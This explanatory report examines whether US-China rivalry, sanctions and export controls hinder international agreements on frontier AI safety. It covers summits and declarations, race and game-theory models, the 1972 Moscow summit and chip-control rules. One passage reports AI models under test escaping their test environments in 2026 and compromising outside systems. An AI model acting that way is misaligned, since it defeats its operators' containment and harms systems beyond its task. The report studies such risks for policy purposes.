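# Whether geopolitical rivalry and sanctions impede international cooperation on frontier AI safety

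## What would cooperation on frontier AI safety consist of?

International cooperation on frontier AI safety is the attempt by governments to work together to reduce the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. It includes agreements between states, the summits and technical bodies where officials prepare them, and promises that companies make to governments. As of early December 2026, nearly all of it is voluntary. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest systems, and the two governments are rivals in trade, technology and military power. Whether that rivalry impedes a joint commitment (an undertaking that states make to each other, legally binding or not) depends partly on what the commitment requires, which could range from little more than a telephone call to opening data centres to a rival's inspectors.

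Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. Few companies develop these systems, mainly because of the compute required. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for a hundred days if each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieved 40 per cent of that in practice. In the United States the main frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, build large models on smaller budgets. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in November 2026 that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity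 to turn AI into a weapon, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

Governments that discuss safety with each other also put legal pressure on each other's firms, through instruments that are easy to confuse. A sanction is an economic penalty that a government imposes on a foreign state, company or person for a political or security purpose. An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, such as advanced AI chips to China. A criminal prosecution is a court case against a person or company accused of breaking a law, which may be a sanctions or export-control law.

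### Dangers that cross borders

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, made the usual case for cooperation in an interview with Goldberg (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). He argued that national measures are necessary, but that AI risks cross borders and countries differ widely in their ability to assess and manage them. How much a state can do alone depends on the particular danger.

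Deliberate misuse is the clearest case. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network or make a pathogen can use a model from any country that offers one. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a user needs to run it. Users can then download the weights, remove the safeguards and work offline, and the developer cannot recall the files. A state that imposes strict safeguards on its own developers therefore gains little if an equally capable foreign model lacks them.

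Domestic defence still helps. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. A government can patch its own systems whatever other states do, but software patches can't stop an epidemic that begins abroad. Poorer states also have far less to defend themselves with. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cites Gill, who pointed to 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

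Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot reliably stop it. During 2026, models under test escaped badly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes an open letter that scientists from 34 countries wrote in response in October. They want developers to isolate cyber-capable models from external networks at first, under independent oversight. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi* summarises a brief in which the UN's scientific panel on AI similarly argues that governments should add protections against runaway AI agents now, before science can explain exactly how such failures happen. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with two of the letter's signatories, did not sign. He regards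 the incidents as mostly engineering failures, with little bearing on any threat to human existence. That dispute greatly affects how much countries should concede for an agreement. It has less bearing on whether the risk crosses borders, since on either view a careless test in one country can lead to a break-in on a server in another.

The third danger is an accident during a race. A developer that expects a competitor to release next month has a reason to cut three months of testing to three weeks, and the resulting harm may fall on other countries. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Guterres warned of such a race to the bottom on safety standards. One state's caution may even backfire if its developers fall behind and the world adopts a careless competitor's system. The evidence for this danger is thinner than for the other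 two. The incidents of 2026 prove that containment failed, but not that fear of a foreign rival was the reason.

In the interview with Goldberg, Gill also warned against looking only at the frontier. Harm can arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or without understanding local conditions, so even a perfect agreement among the few frontier states would leave much of that harm unaddressed.

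### Possible commitments, from the least demanding to the most

Any joint commitment requires a party to give up some freedom of action and some secrecy. The two losses do not always increase together, so the order that follows is rough.

Incident warning is the least demanding form of cooperation. One government tells another that an AI system has done serious harm, or nearly done it, in a way that could reach the other's territory. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Each party gives up only its discretion to keep quiet, but giving a warning is awkward because the government reveals that one of its own systems failed and roughly how. It also indirectly reveals what the system can do and how fast officials noticed. If the system exploited an unknown software flaw,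 the warning may disclose that flaw to the recipient. The 400 scientists go beyond bilateral warnings and ask for an international registry of significant incidents that would eventually become public.

The next form of cooperation is exchanging testing methods. Researchers evaluate a model by setting it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and recording how often it succeeds. If two countries use the same tasks and scoring, each can interpret the other's results. Each party gives up staff time and perhaps a small lead in the science of testing. It must also reveal what it tests for and how, which is harmless for most subjects but sensitive for a few. For example, a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen more or less lists the difficult steps in making one.

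Handing over an unreleased model for testing discloses much more than sharing a method does, and even close allies have quarrelled over it. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported (via NDTV Profit) that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities had deemed them secure. The administration reversed course in October after British lobbying. Asked how long the arrangement would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If the US hesitated to let Britain test its models, an exchange of unreleased models with China is unlikely any time soon, though the episode is not evidence against exchanging methods.

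States can also agree to prohibit particular uses of AI, such as letting a system decide on a nuclear launch. They give up almost nothing if neither side wanted the option, but a lot if their armed forces want it. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Guterres has long supported a ban on autonomous weapons, for example, but that the governments negotiating on them in Geneva merely extended their talks to 2028 shortly before he repeated the demand in November. Compliance with a prohibition can also be very hard to verify, because a party doesn't have to reveal anything when it signs, and a rival who wants proof would have to look inside its military systems.

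Under common release standards, states would agree that no model above a certain level of capability goes on the market until it has passed agreed tests. Each government would give up the right to set its own standard, and a company whose model failed could lose months of sales to a foreign competitor. Evaluators would need access to the model and to the developer's safety records. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by leaders that appears on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, calls for mandatory testing before deployment and for evaluators with "sufficient access to assess risks". French President Emmanuel Macron would go further and make agreement to a set of safety principles a condition of market access, allAfrica reports. That would put pressure on companies whose own governments had not signed any agreement.

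Limits on training are the most demanding form of cooperation. The parties would agree not to train systems beyond a threshold, either at all or until certain safeguards exist. The threshold could be based on compute or tested capability. The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but a developer that passes it takes on extra duties and may continue training. A state that accepted a limit on training would give up the capability and any commercial or military advantage it might bring. It would also have to disclose where its large chip clusters are and some information about what they are doing, because outsiders cannot see a model that is still in training.

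No state has accepted such a limit. The Finnish-Norwegian call comes nearest among the intergovernmental texts of 2026. Its signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking that other parties keep their commitments) and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which is far short of halting development. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", in remarks reproduced by The Daily Jagran. President Xi has spoken warmly of cooperation on open-source AI and access for developing countries, which is different from accepting a limit on one's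 own models.

### What governments have signed

Four large AI summits have produced four declarations, and no government took on a legal obligation in any of them.

| Summit | Who signed | Who held back | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Neither leading AI power | Recognition that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm |
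| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU at leaders' level; 27 and the EU at ministers' level | China | Work towards common risk thresholds; separate safety pledges by 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI, with little on frontier dangers |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Neither leading AI power | Access to AI and its benefits; voluntary initiatives |

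The United States and China thus both signed two texts, and both texts were general. The most demanding promise in the series came from the 16 firms at Seoul, including China's Zhipu. They pledged to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is a kind of training limit, but each company sets its own and no outside body enforces it.

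Technical work has continued more steadily, in a smaller group. In 2024 ten members formed a network of government AI safety institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member, so the body with the most experience in exchanging testing methods lacks one of the two states that matter most.

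China does take part in the UN's two newer bodies, where the difficulty has been with the United States. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel reviews evidence and has no power to make rules. It first met on 3 March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and released a preliminary report on 1 July. At the release, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres noted that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion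 on AI before. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that new co-chairs are now preparing a second Dialogue.

Several more texts appeared in the autumn of 2026. The Finnish-Norwegian call was published on 21 September with 22 signatories. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and the statement is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to HeadTopics.

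On 9 November Macron presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and developers among them promise mechanisms to shut a model down, even during training. They also commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. The arrangements for governments and companies to pass on news of serious incidents are less settled. The signatories see value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements and in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers must meet standards that national authorities set or recognise, so each state still decides its own requirements. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI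 firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies a day after the meeting, and Macron spoke two weeks later of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states there for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wants it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). HeadTopics reports that Gill has said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of pledges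 from Washington or Beijing.

Binding rules exist mostly within single jurisdictions, as with the EU's AI Act. The Council of Europe opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The American accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026 has no formal enforcement mechanism. Britain hopes to use its presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies, to draw up what Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the plan would need the consent of the US president, who has promised to resist it.

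## Why might rivals fail to agree on a danger they share?

Two governments can both believe that frontier AI is dangerous and still refuse a joint commitment that would make both safer. One may doubt that the other will comply, resent what the other gains, or expect the other to grow strong enough to abandon the agreement. Either may also face opposition at home. These obstacles need different remedies. For example, proof of compliance helps a state that fears cheating, but not one that fears what its rival would gain while complying.

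### Mistrust

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to develop frontier AI carefully or to race. They decide at the same time, and neither can see what the other is doing. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A state that races alone wins the lead but runs a higher risk of an accident than if both took care, so its payoff is 3 rather than the 4 it would get from mutual care. Both states prefer mutual care to any other outcome.

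Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Care then brings A an average of 4p, while racing brings 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Care is at least as good as racing only if 4p ≥ p + 2, so p must be at least 2/3. If A thinks B is 60 per cent likely to be careful, A should race (2.6 against 2.4), although it would much rather both were careful. B makes the same calculation about A. Even if neither state has hostile aims, B may race merely because it suspects that A doubts its intentions, and A's doubts then turn out to be correct.

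*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a system safe, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 19 per cent with two developers and 65 per cent with ten.

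How far trust can help depends on the payoff to a state that races alone. If that payoff were 5 instead of 3, each state would do best by racing whatever the other did, and both would end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which many arguments for racing assume. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and rejects this view of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). It argues that racing sacrifices safety, that its supporters may overestimate the prize, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. If it is right, the payoffs are closer to those in the first table than to the prisoner's dilemma, and two states that could reassure each other would have no reason to race.

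### Relative gains

Reassurance is not enough if states also care about relative gains, meaning what each gains compared with its rival. In the game, each state's payoff then becomes its original payoff minus w times its rival's original payoff, where w measures how much the state minds its rival doing well.

If both are careful, each now values the result at 4 − 4w. A lone racer still gets 3, because its rival gets 0. So when B is careful, A does better by racing if w is above 1/4, since 3 is then larger than 4 − 4w. When B races, A gets 2 − 2w by racing and −3w by being careful, so racing is better for any positive w. A modest dislike of the rival's success, with w just above 1/4, therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does best by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual care to mutual racing (4 − 4w is larger than 2 − 2w for any w below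 1).

Concern for relative gains still makes mistrust harder to overcome when its weight, w, is below 1/4. A needs to believe that B will take care with a probability of at least (2 + w)/(3 − 3w), which is 78 per cent at w = 0.1 and 92 per cent at w = 0.2.

Political scientists argued for years about how large w is in practice. Scholars such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod held that institutions and repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile even without a world government. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood realism, the school that stresses power and insecurity. As he describes the realist view, the absence of any authority above states inhibits cooperation even when states share interests, and institutions can't change that. He noted that Arthur Stein, one of the scholars he was answering, assumed actors who "focus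 on their own returns", which amounts to setting w at zero in the game.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors and give a good reason to treat their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. But he found that relative gains matter much less if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still with more than two competitors. A state that refuses a useful deal to hold back one rival falls behind all the others that accept similar deals. Larger numbers also encourage free riding, in which each state leaves restraint to the rest. Frontier AI is close to Snidal's two-actor case, since American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest systems.

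Some of the disagreement disappears if w depends on a state's circumstances. A government has good reason to resent its rival's gains if the rival could later turn them into military threats, but less reason if war would ruin both sides. The kind of commitment also matters, because a warning about an escaped AI agent adds little to the rival's power, whereas an unreleased model handed over for testing might add a great deal.

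### Promises that a stronger state could break

A state may trust its rival's present intentions and still expect it to break a promise in five years. This is the commitment problem, and its best-known statement is about war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight, given that fighting is costly and some settlement would nearly always leave both better off. His two main answers were that states have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it, and that they sometimes can't bind themselves to a settlement both would prefer.

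An example with invented numbers shows how the inability to make binding promises can lead to war. Two states, A and B, share something worth 100 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, which would cost each of them 10 and give the winner everything from then on. If only this year mattered, any split that gave each side at least 40 would be better than fighting. But if the next five years also matter, and B's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent after this year, B could then expect 440 from a war over the remaining 500, so it would leave A no more than 60. Even if B gave A all of this year's 100, A would get at most 160, while fighting now is worth 290 to it. An equal split of 300 each over the six years would be better for both than war, but B can't prove today that it will honour the split once it is stronger. Fearon explains preventive war in this way.

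For frontier AI, the alternative to agreement is more likely to be a race than a war, but the same reasoning applies. If the leading state slows down, its rival may catch up and then demand new terms. The trailing state fears that an agreement will preserve the leader's advantage until the leader chooses to use it.

Powell (2006) concluded that disputes over things that can't be divided are also commitment problems. Rivals could in principle draw lots for such a prize or have the winner compensate the loser, but it is hard to make the loser accept the draw or the winner hand over the compensation. This reasoning would cover supremacy in AI, which some people think is a special case because it can't be shared.

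Unlike the settlement in the example, a limit on training would slow the shift in power. But a party that secretly broke the limit might gain its lead before anyone noticed, so the parties would need a way to inspect each other. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* builds on Fearon's argument to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This assumes that the lead would be decisive and that a rival would see it coming in time to attack, and both assumptions are open to doubt. An incident channel raises the problem of shifting power only slightly, because neither side becomes much stronger by keeping its promise to warn the other.

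### Domestic politics

Decisions in real states involve many people and institutions, although the analysis so far has treated each state as a single decision-maker. A US president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Companies that would lose sales and agencies that would lose freedom of action can object long before a treaty reaches the Senate.

On 11 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and his advisers discussed a proposed agreement with the Soviet Union to prevent accidents at sea, and the chief obstacle in that conversation was another part of the American government. American and Soviet ships and aircraft often came dangerously close to each other, and the Soviet negotiators wanted to discuss fixed minimum distances. *Summit in the Balance* (2006), a chapter of the US State Department's documentary history, includes a transcript of the conversation. Secretary of State William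 Rogers thought the Soviet Union had a good point. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, said that the intelligence services were "violently opposed" to fixed limits, partly because some missions entered Soviet waters illegally. Nixon's main worry was keeping the military intelligence people happy.

Politics at home can also push a leader towards agreement. The State Department's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985) says that Nixon's popularity fell sharply after the invasion of Cambodia in 1970, and that he began to look for a dramatic peace move. His interest in a summit with the Soviet Union grew as the 1972 election approached. According to American briefing notes on the arms talks, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), the administration could not get its full missile-defence programme through Congress under any circumstances. It therefore gave up little by agreeing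 to limit missile defences.

### A model of the race

Several researchers have turned these ideas into formal models of an AI race. The best known comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

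A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e stands for enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. In the model, every team chooses its best reply to the others. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2, meaning the most capable team possible has twice the head start that a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

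| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Their own capability | 33.3% | 18.8% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 22.9% | 67.2% |

Enmity and extra competitors raise the risk, as expected. The effect of information is less intuitive. If two teams with e = 1 know nothing and one reduces its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55%, but any win is now 10 percentage points more likely to end in disaster. These effects cancel out, and a deeper cut would leave the team worse off, so both teams remain fully safe.

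Suppose the teams can now see each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader keeps its safety above 0.3, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own precautions. The runner-up has reason to do so, because some chance of success is better than losing, which is worth zero to it. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Closer races are more dangerous because the leader has to cut its safety further to stay ahead, and the teams can now see when a race is close.

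The result has exceptions. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent if teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, 78 per cent if they know only their own, and 67 per cent if they know everyone's. In this case, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest. These percentages are not forecasts for frontier AI because the value of µ there is unknown.

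The dangerous information in the model is about how close a rival is to success. Information about how careful the rival is being would have helped both states in the first game, so the model is not an argument against openness between governments. But one message can carry both kinds of information, as when a government reports an incident and thereby reveals what its systems can do. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and they suggest that teams might make agreements to leave a dangerous equilibrium. Their model includes no agreements, and each team makes only one choice before the race ends.

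*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends earlier models by having developers promise, before the race, to give away part of any extremely large profits. A team has less to fear from losing if it expects that it, or at least the world, will share in the benefits. But the winner has to keep its promise after the race, so the commitment problem returns.

*To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single choice with many rounds of development, and in each round a team can take precautions or skip them. Teams that skip precautions move faster, but the more often they do so, the more likely they are to suffer a setback. The setback hurts only the team that took the risk, which gives that team more reason for caution than a disaster that falls on everyone would. The model therefore describes risks like a failed product better than risks like an engineered epidemic.

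The risk of being caught can also discourage unsafe work. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a team that others catch ignoring safety gets nothing. Suppose the market is worth 12 per round, precautions cost 1 and unsafe teams are twice as fast. Two safe teams then get 5 each. An unsafe team facing a safe one gets 8 if it escapes detection, so it averages more than 5 only if the chance of detection is below 3/8. In a market, customers and regulators impose that penalty, but it is much less clear who would impose it between hostile states.

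*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in such races. Participants in a game chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Differences in appetite for risk did not fully explain the pattern. This fits the idea that knowing one's position can be harmful. However, governments may behave differently from participants in a stylised game, because they have advisers, months to think and far more to lose.

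### The case for agreements between enemies

In 1961, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear forces, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* that hostility is a reason to make agreements. They used "arms control" for all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies that make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Such cooperation requires both sides to see that some outcomes would be bad for each of them, but it does not require friendship or even a formal treaty. Friendly countries seldom need arms control. Britain and France, for example, have no treaty to limit each other's nuclear weapons.

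In the first game, the worse a race would be, the less trust the two states need. If mutual racing is worth 1 to each of them instead of 2, being careful is the better choice once the other side is careful with probability above 1/2, down from 2/3. Fear of a mutual race does not reduce the problem of relative gains, because the temptation to race against a careful rival is as strong as before. That temptation weakens only if governments believe that racing is dangerous even for the winner. If a lone racer got 2 instead of 3, racing would be best in every case only if w exceeded 1/2. A government that expects to control whatever it builds has little reason to fear winning, so the dispute over loss of control, in which Yann LeCun and the scientists who signed October's open letter take opposite sides, bears directly on whether rivals can cooperate.

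### The Moscow summit of May 1972

The 1972 Moscow summit succeeded despite hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, which suggests that hostility alone is not enough to prevent agreement. Nixon was due in Moscow in late May to sign the results of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). On 30 March, North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, had launched a major offensive against South Vietnam. American bombers accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships during the strikes that followed, according to the Nixon Foundation's *Keeping Moscow Off Balance* (2018). On 30 April, Nixon wrote to Kissinger that "we cannot let the Soviet Summit be the primary consideration", and that he meant to cancel it himself if the war did not improve by 15 May. On 8 May, he announced the mining of North Vietnam's ports, including Haiphong, through which Soviet supplies arrived.

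Kissinger later wrote in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that these actions threatened everything he had built up in his private talks with the Soviet ambassador. Yet the Soviet reply of 11 May was mild. Kissinger pointed out to colleagues that it promised continued support for North Vietnam but did not threaten to break the blockade. Nixon received the Soviet trade minister the same day, and the minister answered "Was there any doubt?" when reporters asked whether the summit was still on.

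The CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972), a memorandum from the week of the Moscow summit, describes indecision among Soviet leaders behind a business-as-usual façade. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted better relations with the West but also had to appear to defend his allies. CIA analysts concluded that he decided around 15 May to go ahead with the summit. He called a meeting of the party's Central Committee for 19 May to endorse his position, and the Ukrainian party leader, Petro Shelest, an outspoken critic of the policy, lost his post. The analysts inferred much of this from newspaper articles and officials' travel. The National Security Archive's *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1972* (2012), which draws on a Soviet official's diary, also depicts Brezhnev negotiating arms control while American forces were bombing his ally North Vietnam.

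Nixon arrived in Moscow on 22 May. The two leaders signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that restricted the number of offensive missile launchers. Together these became known as SALT I. The same week, other representatives of the two governments signed the agreement on incidents at sea.

The Soviet leaders had several reasons not to cancel the summit. West Germany's parliament was about to vote on treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland. The CIA analysts thought Brezhnev had staked even more prestige on these treaties than on the summit, and Kissinger reckoned that Moscow had to act as though the summit was still on if it wanted them ratified. The treaties passed on 17 May. The Soviet leaders were also anxious about Nixon's opening to China. And the arms talks were far advanced, since the two governments had announced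 a year earlier that they would conclude the two missile agreements together.

Both governments still cared about relative gains during SALT. The American briefing notes presented SALT as stopping some Soviet programmes while American ones continued. According to the State Department historians, Soviet leaders greatly valued a separate statement of principles because they saw it as American recognition of their full equality. Each government could therefore claim a different kind of gain. Agreement was also easier because each side kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, so a small advantage in numbers was worth little. A lead in frontier AI may be worth more, which makes the 1972 agreements an imperfect guide to an agreement that would limit AI training.

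Similar shocks ended or prevented other summits of the period. Jain recalls in *Mr Nixon's Mission to Moscow* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev broke up the Paris summit of 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and that President Lyndon Johnson dropped a visit to Moscow after Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in 1968. In June 1979 President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty that further limited strategic weapons. Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the United States never ratified it.

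## How do sanctions and legal enforcement reach across borders?

The shocks that threatened Soviet-American summits were mostly military, whereas the United States and China more often put pressure on each other through licences, blacklists and criminal charges. These fall on companies and individuals, many of them in third countries. Such measures are extraterritorial when a state uses them to govern conduct outside its territory. China's government calls the American use of extraterritorial measures "long-arm jurisdiction", but it has built up a comparable set of its own since 2021.

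### How American rules bind foreigners

A Malaysian company is not normally subject to American law, so American export law attaches its duties to goods. The Export Administration Regulations apply to an American chip wherever it is. If they require a licence for a Malaysian firm to resell the chip to an Indonesian one, the Malaysian firm must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. *Navigating Through The Gordian Knot* (2026), an article by the Chinese law firm Llinks Law Offices, explains that each resale abroad counts as a new event with its own duties.

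Other duties depend on who the buyer is. The US Commerce Department's Entity List identifies foreign organisations to which nobody may supply controlled items without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation, without a court conviction, if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers everywhere must then stop supplying those items or apply for a licence, which officials often refuse, but the listing imposes no direct duty on the organisation itself. Zhipu, the Chinese developer that joined the safety pledges at Seoul in 2024, has been on the list since January 2025, when US officials accused it of helping China's military modernisation.

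The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods that have never been in the United States. A maker needs an American licence if it uses certain American technology or software, or a plant that depends on American equipment, and the item is going to a destination or recipient covered by the rule. This applies even if the factory, seller and buyer are all foreign. Almost every advanced chip meets the first condition because chip factories rely on American tools. In 2020 the United States applied a version of the rule to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped shipping chips to Huawei that September. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach to chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build.

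Sanctions work mainly by restricting access to money. Primary sanctions bind Americans and any transaction that passes through the United States, which includes most international payments in dollars. Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners whose business has no American connection. A foreign bank that serves a sanctioned customer may not be breaking any law that applies to it, but the US Treasury can still cut it off from American banks. The Treasury did this in 2012 to Bank of Kunlun, a Chinese bank that had handled business for Iranian banks. The strength of the threat depends on how much a bank needs dollars.

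Before the affiliates rule, often called the 50% rule, a company on the Entity List could buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. From 29 September 2025, the rule extended the list's restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations together held at least half the shares. If one listed firm owned 30 per cent of a company and another owned 20 per cent, suppliers had to treat that company as if it were listed. China announced its own new export controls on 9 October, and Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of that month. Each government then suspended its new measures until 10 November 2026.

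The affiliates rule was due to return automatically on that date unless the United States extended the suspension. Llinks Law Offices report that negotiators agreed in September 2026 to prolong the truce until 10 January 2027. The Commerce Department would also have had to act, because an agreement between negotiators does not amend an American regulation. On 27 November the firm described the rule as still not in operation, which suggests that the suspension survived, but this is not conclusive because parts of the same article refer to 10 November as still to come. The firm calls the consensus behind the truce "temporary, revocable and non-justiciable", the last term meaning that no court could enforce it. This is the commitment problem again, since either government can bring its measures back when it thinks it would gain.

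### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Export controls on chips originally governed where the chips were sent. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced ones, but renting time on them in other countries appeared to be legal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of the world's largest AI chip importers as a result. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally.

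On 16 November 2026 the US government filed a rule to close that route, and it took effect three days later. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of compute to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The 22 embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

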